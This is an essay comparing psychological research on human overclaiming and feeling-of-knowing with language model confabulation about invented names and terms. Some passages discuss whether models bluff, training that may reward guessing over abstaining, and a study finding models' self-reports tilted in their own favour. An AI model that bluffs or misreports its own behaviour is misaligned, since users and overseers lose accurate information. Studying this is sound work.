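# What research on human overclaiming teaches about language model confabulation

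## What do overclaiming, bluffing and confabulation mean, and how could they be told apart?

Overclaiming is claiming to know something that one does not know. Psychologists measure it most directly with foils, invented items mixed in among real ones. Nobody can know a thing that does not exist, so any claim to know a foil is false. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, also make false claims to knowledge, and researchers now test them with invented items too. The false claims of people and models look alike, but it is hard to tell whether they have similar causes, because what happens inside a person or a model before the claim is hard to observe.

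One such foil is the word "cholarine". In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues gave university students a questionnaire that listed it with "asteroid", "alloy" and "photon" among the physical-science items. The students rated their familiarity with each item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6. Some people rate a word like this above zero. They may be thinking of chlorine, as Paulhus and colleagues suggest, or they may take the word for a misprint. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), which spells the foil "choraline", describes giving the same kind of questionnaire to an early GPT model. The model scored perfectly twice, and the researchers dropped the measure.

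A model can pass a list of that kind and still fail when a question assumes the invented thing exists. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up thousands of names by recombining pieces of real ones. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, where the "Delta Air train crash" happened. The model said it happened in North Tarrytown, New York, and was also known by another name, which it gave.

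Confabulation here means a language model's fluent, specific and false statement about something it doesn't know. Many papers call this hallucination. Neurologists use "confabulation" for false memories that a patient, often one with brain damage, recounts without intending to deceive. A model's confabulation involves no memory of a lived past, and the word leaves open whether anything like intent is behind the statement. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on scores for tasks that a computer can check. Either stage could contribute to confabulation. When the question is where a crash happened, a town in New York is a plausible continuation of the text, and a rater who doesn't look it up may prefer that answer to "I don't know".

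Bluffing is answering as if one knew the answer while aware that one does not. A student who does not know a date but writes a plausible one on an exam is bluffing. Another student might write the same wrong date without bluffing, because they misremember it. Both could have abstained, which means declining to answer or saying that they did not know.

### Discrimination and criterion

The number of false claims people make depends both on how well they tell real items from invented ones and on how readily they claim to know an item. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, measures the two separately.

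On a questionnaire with 120 real items and 30 nonexistent ones, called foils (the same size as the one that contains "cholarine"), claiming to know a real item is a hit and claiming to know a foil is a false alarm. Respondent A might claim to know 84 real items and 3 foils, and respondent B 108 real items and 9 foils. B looks like the worse offender for claiming three times as many foils, but also looks better informed for claiming 24 more real items.

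The theory assumes that every item stirs some degree of familiarity. For foils these degrees scatter in a bell curve around a low average, and for real items they scatter in a curve of the same width around a higher one. A respondent claims each item whose familiarity passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, or in plain words how strong the sense of knowing must be before one claims to know. Two proportions are enough to estimate both:

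d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is about 1.28.

| | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 84/120 = 0.70 | 108/120 = 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 3/30 = 0.10 | 9/30 = 0.30 |
| z(H) | 0.524 | 1.282 |
| z(F) | −1.282 | −0.524 |
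| d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| c | +0.38 | −0.38 |

For both respondents, the real items feel on average 1.81 standard deviations more familiar than the foils. A claims an item only if it feels at least 1.28 standard deviations more familiar than the average foil, while B needs only 0.52. B therefore knows as much as A but claims more readily, and this lower threshold produces both the extra hits and the extra false alarms.

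A total score out of 150 would not show this. If each correct claim and each correct denial earns a point, A scores 111 and B scores 129. B scores higher because four fifths of the items are real, so claiming is usually right. With the same habits on a list of 30 real items and 120 foils, A would score 129 and B would score 111.

In the overclaiming literature, Paulhus and colleagues reverse the sign of c so that a high score means more overclaiming. On their scale, A scores −0.38 and B scores +0.38. *A Brief Guide to Scoring an Overclaiming Questionnaire* uses the same convention and explains that scorers must slightly adjust a rate of exactly 0 or 1 before converting it to z, because otherwise z is not finite. This adjustment is needed for any model that, like the early GPT, claims no foils.

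The value of c doesn't show why a person's threshold is low. If every item, real or invented, feels a little more familiar to one person than to another, and both apply the same threshold, the first person's answers will look exactly as if that person had lowered the threshold. A low criterion could therefore come from boasting or from a reduced ability to find anything unfamiliar. Paulhus Lab's *Overclaiming*, a summary of the method by the group that developed it, treats any claim to know a foil as self-enhancement, meaning an inflated presentation of oneself. The arithmetic alone doesn't support that interpretation. In their 2003 article, Paulhus and colleagues are more careful about the mechanism. They presume that the low threshold comes from an exaggerated sense of familiarity, and they judge the resulting overclaiming to be mainly self-deceptive, which means it is not a bluff.

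The same arithmetic also helps us avoid misreading a model's good record. Among the six models that Jung and Gonen ran on their full set of invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most often, but they also tended to abstain more often on common things that exist. Some of their apparent caution about foils therefore reflects a high criterion, and is weak evidence of whether they can tell a foil from a fact.

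### Monitoring and control

Signal detection describes people's claims. To explain them, psychologists divide the process behind a claim into monitoring, which is judging whether one knows something, and control, which is deciding whether to answer or hold back based on that judgement. The terms come from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which compares monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it. Monitoring receives information about one's own mental work, and control sends instructions. Nelson and Narens argue that the two are logically independent, because sending instructions does not by itself return any information, and because one can imagine a system that observes itself perfectly but cannot change what it does.

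In an experiment they describe, control worked but monitoring failed. Students were told to study a list, taking as long as they liked on each item, until they were sure they would recall everything. They followed the instructions and stopped when they judged that they knew the material, but that judgement was wrong, and they recalled 49% on the later test.

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, turned the distinction into a model of how people answer questions. A person retrieves the best candidate answer, estimates the probability that it is right, and volunteers it if that probability reaches a criterion. The criterion depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. The number of false answers a person volunteers depends on how well the estimated probabilities separate right candidates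 from wrong ones, how closely the decision to answer follows those probabilities, and how high the criterion is. How much the person remembers is a separate matter. Koriat and Goldsmith give the example of an eyewitness who recalls very little but judges each recollection perfectly, so she volunteers only a few details and all of them are correct.

In this setting, discrimination means telling one's own right answers from wrong ones, whereas on the questionnaire it meant telling real items from foils. *No Special K!* (2007) applies signal detection in this form to students who could answer or skip questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Calibration, by contrast, is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A person who gives 50% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, as Koriat and Goldsmith point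 out, but cannot tell which answers to withhold.

Some evidence suggests that the division into two stages also fits language models. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a thousand multiple-choice questions, then gave it the same questions with an option to abstain. The probability the model assigned to its chosen answer in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second far better than the question's difficulty did. The model answered half the time when its confidence was about 77%, and this threshold is its counterpart of a criterion.

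Kumaran and colleagues then intervened inside a different model, Gemma 3 27B. They added to its internal activity a pattern typical of high-confidence trials, or subtracted it. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Using statistical analysis, they attributed about two thirds of the effect to changed confidence and about a quarter to a changed rule for acting on it. This split is somewhat uncertain because they found the pattern by comparing trials by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in the option to abstain. The pattern therefore probably includes some inclination to abstain as well as the judgement about the answer.

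### Three explanations of a false claim

With monitoring and control apart, a confident account of a train crash that never happened has at least three possible explanations.

A person who bluffs has a private signal that they don't know something, but claims to know it anyway to gain something, such as marks, esteem or a listener's approval. If this explanation is right, the signal should show up outside the claim. Someone who bluffs about cholarine should refuse to bet money that it exists, and should give it a low rating on an anonymous form. False claims should become more common when claiming brings a benefit and detection is unlikely, and less common when there is nothing to gain, while the private signal stays the same.

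In metacognitive failure, monitoring goes wrong. The signal is missing or wrong, so the claimant misjudges what they know and makes the false claim sincerely. Their private rating should agree with their public claim, and they should accept the bet and lose it. Anonymity should make little difference. Penalties can still make the claimant more cautious, but this caution will apply to real items and foils alike, changing c but not d′. Only something that improves the judgement itself, such as feedback on past errors, should reduce false claims without also reducing true ones.

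In a failure of control, the signal exists but does not determine the answer, and no aim is involved. Something similar happens when a person nods along to an unfamiliar name in conversation and realises a moment later that it meant nothing to them. As with bluffing, the signal should be recoverable in another way. Unlike bluffs, these false claims should vary with features of the situation unrelated to gain, such as the wording of the question or the required form of the reply, and they should become less frequent when something prompts the use of the judgement before the answer starts.

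When Jung and Gonen asked their six main models directly whether an invented thing existed, the models failed to flag the invention 16.2% of the time. When asked what it meant, they failed 33.4% of the time. The gap is wider in some newer and stronger systems. On a subset of invented technical terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on about 6% of questions about existence and 42% of questions about meaning. So in many cases, a model that can correctly say a term is invented will still define it when asked what it means.

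A failure of control is a natural explanation for that gap, but not the only one. People seldom ask what a nonexistent word means, so the question itself is some evidence that the word is real, and a sensible judge would raise their estimate that it is. If the model does the same, the fault lies in monitoring. Alternatively, training may have favoured giving people what they ask for, in this case a definition, so the model may be bluffing. Choosing between these explanations would require measuring the signal while the model answers the question about meaning, because its verdict on a different question is only indirect evidence.

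Asking the claimant is the easiest way to look for a private signal but, with models, probably the least reliable. *Assessing the nature of large language models* also reports GPT's results on a psychological inventory with separate scales for self-deception and for managing the impressions of others. Compared with human norms, the model scored high on impression management and low on self-deception. That would be the profile of a bluffer if the model's answers could be trusted, but *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a reason to doubt them. It found that models' self-reports are largely generic and tilted in their own favour. On six evaluations where a high score is harmful, models predicted scores 0.15 lower for themselves than for an unnamed agent, and the predictions for the unnamed agent matched the models' own later behaviour at least as accurately. A model's statement that it did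 or didn't bluff therefore gives little information about that model in particular.

People's reports about their own minds can also be unreliable, though the problem is milder than with models. Nelson and Narens treat a person's introspection as an astronomer might treat a telescope of doubtful quality, recording what it shows and checking for distortions against other evidence. Researchers can check a person's report against a later test or a wager, and a model's report against the probabilities behind its answer or the activity inside the network.

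### Why a response to rewards does not prove bluffing

People often make fewer false claims when the penalty for them is larger. This does not show that they knew which of their claims were false, because an honest person who is unsure will also make fewer false claims as the penalty grows. The same applies to a model that guesses less when wrong answers lose it points.

Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment shows how. Their 71 students first answered all 60 questions of a general-knowledge test, guessing where necessary, and gave the probability that each answer was right. They then took the test again and could skip questions. Some gained one Israeli shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, while the others lost ten for each wrong answer. Students who stood to lose one shekel volunteered 30.9 answers on average, and those who stood to lose ten volunteered 26.9.

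Students could have produced this difference without pretending, by giving only answers they thought were probably right and requiring more confidence when the penalty was harsher. The answers they volunteered had a mean confidence of 0.84 under the milder penalty and 0.93 under the harsher one, so the heavier penalty mainly discouraged answers that seemed likely but not certain. That was reasonable, since an answer gains more than it loses on average when confidence is above 50% under the milder penalty, but only above about 91% under the harsher one. When students had to produce the answer themselves rather than pick it from a list, Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that they typically required a confidence of 0.50 under the milder penalty and 0.80 under the harsher one.

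A bluffer and an honest but unsure person would both answer less under the harsher penalty, so the total cannot separate them, but which answers they drop could. The unsure person drops answers of middling confidence, having never offered the hopeless ones, while the bluffer drops answers they privately considered hopeless from the start. Telling these apart requires a measure of confidence for each item from before the rewards were introduced, which the experiment's forced round supplied.

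Even that test can mislead, because the prospect of gain may affect the judgement itself, so that a person who wants to know something comes to feel that they do. Their private confidence then rises along with the claim, and the result looks like metacognitive failure although a motive produced it. *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* (2023) describes a related ambiguity. It finds that ChatGPT's assessments of personality lean towards flattering scores, and speculates that the cause could be an unintentional mistake or strategic pandering, without deciding between them.

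The rewards that shaped a language model mostly came during training, before the conversation began. If training rewarded guesses, the model may keep guessing in a chat where nothing depends on the answer. Reward may therefore explain a false claim even when there is nothing to gain in the moment. But tracing the claim to reward would not show that the model weighs up a gain while it answers.

Kumaran and colleagues come closest to the human design. They instructed models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Whether a model abstained depended on both the threshold and the confidence it had shown earlier, when it could not abstain, as would be true of an honest but unsure student.

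## Do people who claim to know invented things do it to impress?

Researchers first put invented items into surveys because they suspected respondents of flattering themselves. In a consumer survey, Phillips and Clancy (1972) asked people how familiar they were with items that did not exist and added up the ratings. Paulhus and colleagues trace the term "overclaiming" to that survey. Randall and Fernandes (1991) later used a similar sum to correct people's reports of their own unethical behaviour. They found that this sum rose with socially desirable responding, the tendency to describe oneself in flattering terms.

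A list of only foils doesn't measure what a person knows. Stanovich and Cunningham (1992) mixed foils and real authors in equal numbers, then subtracted the share of foils a person claimed from the share of real authors they claimed. They did this to measure knowledge more accurately and did not study the false claims themselves.

Paulhus and Bruce presented a 150-item overclaiming questionnaire at a conference in 1990. Paulhus and Harms (2004), in *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, explain that most of its real items come from the appendix of Hirsch's *Cultural Literacy*, a list of about 4,600 things that an educated American should recognise. The questionnaire has ten categories, from fine arts to consumer products. Each has twelve real items and three foils, which are invented items that look plausible to a non-expert. The foils in the physical sciences are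 "cholarine", "ultra-lipid" and "plates of parallax", which resembles the real item "plate tectonics".

Respondents rate their familiarity from 0 to 6, so there is no obvious point at which a rating becomes a claim. Paulhus and colleagues therefore calculate d′ and c six times, first counting every rating above 0 as a claim, then only ratings above 1, and so on, and average the results. At the lowest cut-off, where even a 1 counts as a claim, students in the first main study claimed familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils.

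In a pilot with 44 students, the readiness to claim, which the researchers call bias (c with its sign reversed), was a stable trait. Students' bias scores correlated 0.80 with their scores eight weeks later, and those who overclaimed in one category tended to overclaim in the others. Reversing the rating scale for one category made no difference, so the students were not just favouring high numbers. We can't tell from this stability why they overclaimed.

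### Narcissism, warnings and instructions to fake

If people claim foils in order to look good, they should also flatter themselves in other ways. To test this, Paulhus and colleagues had 137 students fill in personality questionnaires and then meet in small groups of strangers for 20 minutes a week. After seven weeks, the students rated themselves and one another. Students with higher bias tended to score higher on narcissism, meaning grandiose self-regard within the normal range (coefficient 0.35). Their group members also tended to rate them higher on items such as "brags a lot", and this association was equally strong. Bias was less strongly associated (0.25) with rating one's own intelligence higher than an IQ test justified. These coefficients control for how well each student told real items from foils. If 0.35 were a simple correlation, bias would explain only about 12% of the variation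 in narcissism.

The students also completed two scales meant to separate sincere from deliberate exaggeration. Bias correlated with the Self-Deceptive Enhancement scale (0.30), which targets flattering beliefs that people sincerely hold. It did not correlate with the Impression Management scale (−0.15, not statistically significant), which targets flattering descriptions meant for an audience, or with self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to suit other people (0.11). These results suggest that overclaimers believe what they claim.

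The two scales are weak evidence for that conclusion. Impression management scales ask mostly about virtue, such as whether you ever swear, and a person may want to seem clever without wanting to seem saintly. Paulhus and colleagues themselves note that, when people answer honestly, this scale measures an identity as a good, moral person. On the other scale, the items most closely tied to bias in a later sample were "I am very confident in my judgments" and "I never regret my decisions". Someone who trusts their own sense of familiarity could agree with both and also claim foils, without wanting to look better than they are.

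In a second experiment, Paulhus and colleagues tested whether people would overclaim less if they knew about the foils. They gave 239 students a 90-item version of the questionnaire. On the cover page, some students read that some of the items did not exist, and others read that some were very difficult. The warned students showed lower bias (a coefficient of 0.19 in size). Narcissistic students overclaimed more than others (0.26), and the warning affected them about as much as it affected other students.

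Paulhus and colleagues think the warning made students conscious of possible embarrassment. But the warning, like the penalties in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, would also make honest, unsure students more cautious. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers analysed only those warned students who had noticed the warning. People who read a cover page carefully may also rate items carefully, so this selection could explain some of the difference between the groups.

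When asked if they had seen the warning, narcissistic students were more likely to say yes whether or not their cover page contained one, so they were overclaiming about the questionnaire itself.

In the next experiment, 76 students took part in a class exercise in faking. They rated one 30-item list honestly, then a different one so as to make an impression "as positive as possible". Their answers were anonymous, and they all knew that the lists contained foils. Bias rose in the faking round by about half a standard deviation of the individual changes, a figure calculated here from the reported test statistic. The honest round always came first, but earlier research put the effect of merely repeating a questionnaire at only about 0.15. So people can bluff on this questionnaire when asked, but the experiment gives little information about whether they do so unasked.

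Narcissistic students again overclaimed somewhat more in both rounds, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.17. Correcting for the shortened questionnaires raised these to 0.34 and 0.29. The original pattern was weaker in a final group of 157 students, who rated the items at home. Their overclaiming correlated 0.19 with narcissism, 0.24 with self-deceptive enhancement and −0.06 with impression management. Those who overclaimed more also reported higher self-esteem (0.30), but friends and relatives did not judge them better adjusted than the other students.

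Paulhus and colleagues concluded that overclaiming is mainly self-deceptive because narcissists overclaimed more with or without a warning, and whether they were told to be honest or to fake. The anonymous honest round gives this conclusion some support, since a bluffer has little to gain without an audience. But the consistent link is weaker evidence than they suggest, because narcissists might either bluff more or trust their memory more than other people in every setting.

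How the researchers chose the foils is also a problem. They report keeping the ones that "worked", meaning those that helped to tell narcissists from other people. A questionnaire built this way will tend to show a link with narcissism, and one with different foils may not.

### Weaker links in later samples

Later research has mostly found a weaker link between overclaiming and narcissism. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* (Keller, Bieleke and colleagues, 2021) cites an online sample of more than 1,500 people in which the correlation was only 0.12, and four studies with 1,300 people in total that found no meaningful correlation between overclaiming and a trait related to narcissism.

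In their own survey, Keller and colleagues asked 168 people, mostly students, to rate their familiarity with 16 mathematical concepts. Three were invented: "saturated number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction". Sixty-four percent of participants claimed some familiarity with at least one of the three. Keller and colleagues reasoned that personality traits would reveal the motive. Narcissism would point to self-flattery, Machiavellianism to a calculated attempt to manipulate the questioner, and psychopathy to impulse. None of these traits had a correlation with overclaiming stronger than 0.08 in either direction.

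They also expected overclaimers to take more risks, because a person who knowingly makes a false claim risks getting caught. Participants rated their own willingness to take risks, pumped up virtual balloons that could burst, and invested money whose return depended on a coin flip or on another person. Overclaiming did not predict risk-taking on any of these measures. This is only weak evidence against bluffing, because bluffing carried little risk when nobody was going to question participants about subjunctive scaling.

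Overclaiming did correlate with confidence in solving mathematical problems (0.30) and with claimed familiarity with the real concepts (0.31). These correlations fit a general feeling of comfort with mathematics better than a wish to impress. The null results are limited, though, because the survey measured each trait with only a few questions, used only three foils, and could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.21 or more. It can't rule out a link as small as the 0.12 in the larger sample.

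The motive scales may also not measure what they are meant to. In an online survey of 798 students at a German university, overclaiming was unrelated to narcissism (−0.01) and self-deceptive enhancement (0.03) but correlated with impression management (0.35), the deliberate scale. This is close to the reverse of the 2003 pattern. If overclaiming correlates with the deliberate scale in one sample and the self-deceptive scale in another, neither scale is a reliable guide to why people overclaim.

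The same survey measured overconfidence by subtracting students' scores on a knowledge test from their average confidence in their answers. Overclaiming correlated only 0.26 with overconfidence. The analysts also looked for common dimensions behind all the measures, but none accounted for much of the overclaiming. In this sample, overclaiming, overconfidence and socially desirable responding were largely separate, even though all three look like ways of thinking too well of oneself.

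*Detecting Applicant Faking With a Context-Specific Overclaiming Questionnaire* summarises other studies that tested the self-enhancement explanation against its rivals. Goecke and colleagues (2020) found overclaiming largely independent of both self-enhancement and the ability to fake. Steger and colleagues (2021) found it largely independent of cheating on knowledge tests, which doesn't fit well with the idea that overclaimers are habitually dishonest about what they know. Müller and Moshagen argue that overclaiming may be automatic. They compare it to hindsight bias, in which people who learn an answer come to believe they knew it all along.

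### When a job depends on the answer

Most of these studies asked people to rate items when nothing depended on the result. In *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when the result matters to the people answering. They started from expectancy theory, according to which people fake when they want an outcome, think faking will help them get it, and believe they can fake well.

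The theory could explain why two earlier experiments conflict. Bing and colleagues (2011) found that overclaiming revealed faking, while Feeney and Goffin (2015) found almost no sign that it did. Both used academic questionnaires, but participants in the 2011 experiment imagined applying to a university, while those in the 2015 experiment imagined applying for a retail job. Claiming to know obscure academic terms might help someone get into a university, but it would do little to help them get a job in a shop.

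Dunlop and colleagues tested this by having 252 people rate the same lists twice, once honestly and once as if applying to be an accounts clerk, in varying order. One list covered business and computing and included invented terms such as "solvency matrices". The other covered the topics from the original questionnaire that were least relevant to the job. In the application round, bias rose by 0.75 standard deviations on the relevant list and by 0.43 on the irrelevant one. Participants inflated their claims more where it would help them, as one would expect if they were bluffing, and this is hard to explain by faulty memory alone.

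They had also filled in a personality questionnaire in both rounds, so the researchers could see who had embellished their answers to get the job. This embellishment correlated 0.39 with overclaiming about job-relevant items in the application round, but −0.02 with overclaiming about the same items in the honest round. So people who claimed foils in the honest round were no more likely than anyone else to embellish their answers when applying for the job. This is some of the best evidence that an overclaiming questionnaire can pick up two kinds of overclaiming with different causes.

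The pattern among real applicants is consistent with faking, but less conclusive. Dunlop and colleagues gave 519 people who wanted to become firefighters in Western Australia a list that included a "square-sided drill" and a "Jackson pulley". Those who overclaimed more also gave more flattering answers on a social desirability scale (0.24). Among the 134 who reached an interview, the interviewers saw them as doing more to promote or ingratiate themselves (0.21). They also described themselves as slightly more honest and humble (0.10). But nobody had measured the applicants when no job was at stake, so the researchers could not tell how much of the overclaiming was due to the application.

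An experiment with real pay filled part of that gap. People recruited online first rated political terms in what they thought was an ordinary research survey. Three weeks later, the researchers invited them to apply for an unusually well-paid task and said they wanted people who knew about politics. Among the 259 who completed every stage, bias was 0.38 standard deviations higher in the application than in the survey. Claims rose more among those who thought a good score would help them get the work.

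The researchers then hired everyone. They paid an extra dollar for each opinion on eight political propositions, one of them nonsense, and told people to skip any they didn't know enough about. People who had overclaimed more in their application were more likely to give an opinion on the nonsensical proposition, even after the researchers controlled for overclaiming in the earlier research survey. Dunlop and colleagues treat such an opinion as deviant behaviour. A person could also give one sincerely, by mistaking the proposition for a real one, but people prone to that mistake should have overclaimed in the research survey too.

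*Detecting Applicant Faking With a Context-Specific Overclaiming Questionnaire* also measures discrimination. The researchers gave 123 people, none of them psychology students, a list of 36 real psychological terms and 12 invented ones, such as "visnophobia". The participants first answered honestly, then answered again as if applying for a valuable psychology scholarship, in whatever way would give them the best chance of getting it. Average bias rose from −0.95 to 0.52, while discrimination (d′) barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.37. A respondent with these average scores and a single threshold would claim to know about 12% of the invented terms in the honest round and 63% in the application round. For real terms, the figures would be about 23% and 76%.

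Participants had lowered their threshold for claiming between the rounds, without learning anything new, and those with higher bias admitted to more faking afterwards. The fixed order may have contributed a little to the rise, because every foil was slightly familiar by the second round. The rise is much larger than the one in the paid experiment, probably because these instructions were close to a request to fake.

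### How much of it is deliberate?

When nothing depends on the answer, most overclaiming is probably not deliberate. People claim to know invented things even when they answer anonymously and are told to be honest, and those who do so are not the ones who later fake to get a job. Most of the claims are also weak, and someone trying to impress would have little reason to make a weak claim. In the survey by Keller and colleagues, nearly two thirds of the participants claimed an invented concept, but only about 7% reached the midpoint of the scale.

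When a job or a scholarship depends on the answer, people add deliberate claims to this baseline. Dunlop and colleagues similarly suspect that memory errors and self-deception produce the overclaiming seen at low stakes, and that a desirable reward adds another cause. The share of human overclaiming that is deliberate depends on how much people want the reward and whether the claim would help them get it. The increase was modest in the experiment with real pay, which is probably the better guide to ordinary life. Few people claimed to know the foils even when they were applying.

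A comparison between people and language models therefore depends on which people we mean. A student who hesitantly rates their familiarity with "cholarine" as 1 on an anonymous form is probably making an honest mistake, whereas an applicant who claims to know solvency matrices because the job calls for it is bluffing.

A single questionnaire score can't show whether someone is bluffing or sincerely finds the foils familiar. Suppose two applicants each claim to know 9 of the 30 foils and the same number of real items. One finds all nine foils familiar, while the other finds three familiar and bluffs about the other six. Their scores for bias and accuracy will be identical. A third applicant could match them by using a rating of 1 to mean "I might have heard of it". Identifying the bluffer would require each person's answers to a similar list from an occasion when they had nothing to gain,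 or some other private sign of what they believed.

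## Why do people sincerely feel that they know things that do not exist?

A student who rates "cholarine" as slightly familiar on an anonymous form gains nothing by it, so the word probably does feel a little familiar. Psychologists first studied such feelings using questions that had real answers. People who can't recall a name are often sure that they know it and would pick it out of a list. This conviction, called the feeling of knowing, is one way people monitor their own memory, and it can be wrong.

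Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested how far people could trust the feeling of knowing in two small experiments, with 22 and 16 participants. Participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions, predicted whether they would recognise the answers they had failed to recall, and then took a multiple-choice test. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, give a sample question that asks which planet is the largest in the solar system and offers Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Hart's participants predicted their successes and failures fairly well. By the time Nelson and colleagues reviewed the procedure, researchers had repeated it in dozens of experiments and had usually found that predictions were better than chance but far from perfect.

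Hart thought people had an internal monitor that directly detects whether an item is in memory. Such a monitor would save them from searching for things they had never learned. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to a computer disk's directory, which shows whether a file exists without opening it.

False claims to know invented items are hard to reconcile with that view. People have no memory of cholarine, so the monitor should detect nothing. It might misfire occasionally, but that would not explain why false claims vary with the items around the invented one and with people's opinion of their own expertise. The main alternative is that people have no such directory and instead infer that they know something from cues, which can be present without the knowledge.

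### Familiar words in the question

Reder (1987) found one such cue in the words of the question itself. Participants judged how common various words were, and some of the words later appeared in general-knowledge questions. Seeing the words beforehand made people more inclined to feel, at a quick first glance, that they knew the answer, but no more likely to recall or recognise it (reviewed in Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001, *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*).

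Arithmetic allowed a stricter test, because experimenters could control what people had seen. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, had participants practise two-digit problems such as 23 × 27. Before each problem, participants quickly decided whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to work it out. At first these decisions seemed to reflect real knowledge, since people who had often practised a problem both knew the answer and felt that they did. But when the researchers separately varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw the parts, the feeling of knowing depended on how often they had seen the parts. After repeated practice on 25 + 39, people were more inclined to think they could retrieve the answer to 25 × 39, which they had never seen.

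People can also feel more strongly that they know something without being better able to recall it. Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, taught people pairs of words and later used the first word of each pair as a cue for the second. Participants who had already seen the cue in an unrelated task felt more strongly that they knew its partner, but recalled it no more often. Generating the partner during study, instead of just reading it, improved recall but didn't change the feeling. Cue familiarity isn't the only source of the feeling, however, because in a further experiment with general-knowledge questions, exposure to the answer after a first attempt at recall also strengthened it.

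None of these experiments used foils, but they suggest why some foils work. "Plates of parallax" joins two words that many students have met in science lessons. A student who recognises both may mistake that recognition for knowledge of the phrase. This error makes foils feel more like real items, so it should lower discrimination (d′) and not just the criterion. A foil made of strange syllables should be much easier to reject, because people also treat unfamiliarity as a sign that they don't know. Koriat and Levy-Sadot cite experiments in which making a question more familiar made people slower to say "don't know" and led more of them to claim wrongly that they knew the answer.

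### Whatever comes to mind

Koriat argues that searching for an answer gives people another cue to whether they know it. Fragments, associations and half-remembered names come to mind. People can't directly check whether these are right, so they go by how much comes to mind and how easily. Koriat calls this the accessibility account, and it predicts that wrong fragments will strengthen the feeling of knowing just as right ones do.

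To test this, Koriat showed 30 students at the University of Haifa 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, the students spent about 18 seconds naming the colours in which words appeared, which kept them from rehearsing the letters. They then reported as many letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing for that string if they gave a wrong one, so they had good reason not to guess. Finally, they rated from 0 to 100 their chance of recognising the string, then tried to pick it out of eight.

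| Letters reported, right or wrong | Mean feeling of knowing | Strings later recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

The feeling of knowing grew with the number of letters students reported, and recognition roughly did too. Koriat then compared strings for which students had reported the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. More wrong letters went with a stronger feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons, and with poorer recognition in 15 of 19, leaving out one tie. Twice, a student got all four letters wrong by reporting the complete string from the previous trial, and the feeling of knowing in these two cases averaged 90.

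Even if wrong letters feel like knowledge, the students could predict their recognition well because 88.8% of the letters they reported were correct. What comes to mind is usually right, so people who judge what they know by how much comes to mind will usually be right too. The number of letters the students reported predicted their recognition about as well as their own ratings did. Their predictions were therefore accurate more because their memory was good than because they had insight into it, and such predictions should be inaccurate wherever most of what comes to mind is wrong.

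*Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) used general-knowledge questions to separate feeling that you know an answer from knowing it. Thirty-six students answered 95 questions and rated their chance of recognising each correct answer among four options. Many of the questions were deceptive, meaning that most of the answers people gave were wrong. When asked for the first Roman emperor, 14 students gave a name, and none said Augustus. On the deceptive questions they felt surest about, students put their chance of recognising the answer at 94.3% on average, but they recognised it 30.5% of the time. Guessing would have given 25%. On the questions that weren't deceptive, they were only slightly overconfident.

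To the students, a wrong answer felt much more like a right answer than like having no answer. Their ratings averaged 94.8% after right answers, 84.2% after wrong answers and 59.1% when no answer came. The gap between right and wrong answers shows that the students had some sense of their accuracy, which Koriat suggests came from right answers coming to mind more easily. Students could also feel sure without producing an answer. When they had left a deceptive question blank, their higher ratings averaged 91.8%, but they recognised only 36.3% of the answers. This is similar to an overclaiming questionnaire, where people rate how familiar something is without having to say what it is.

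An invented item can be seen as the extreme case of a deceptive question, because it has no right answer and anything that comes to mind about it is misleading. Whether anything comes to mind seems to depend on how familiar the question is. Israeli students did not know which American state Yale University is in, but 42% gave an answer, and they named nine different states. Those who gave no answer still put their chance of recognising the right state at 45%, but they recognised it only 8% of the time. When Koriat asked other students about the College of William and Mary, a much less familiar name, they gave no answers and had little feeling of knowing.

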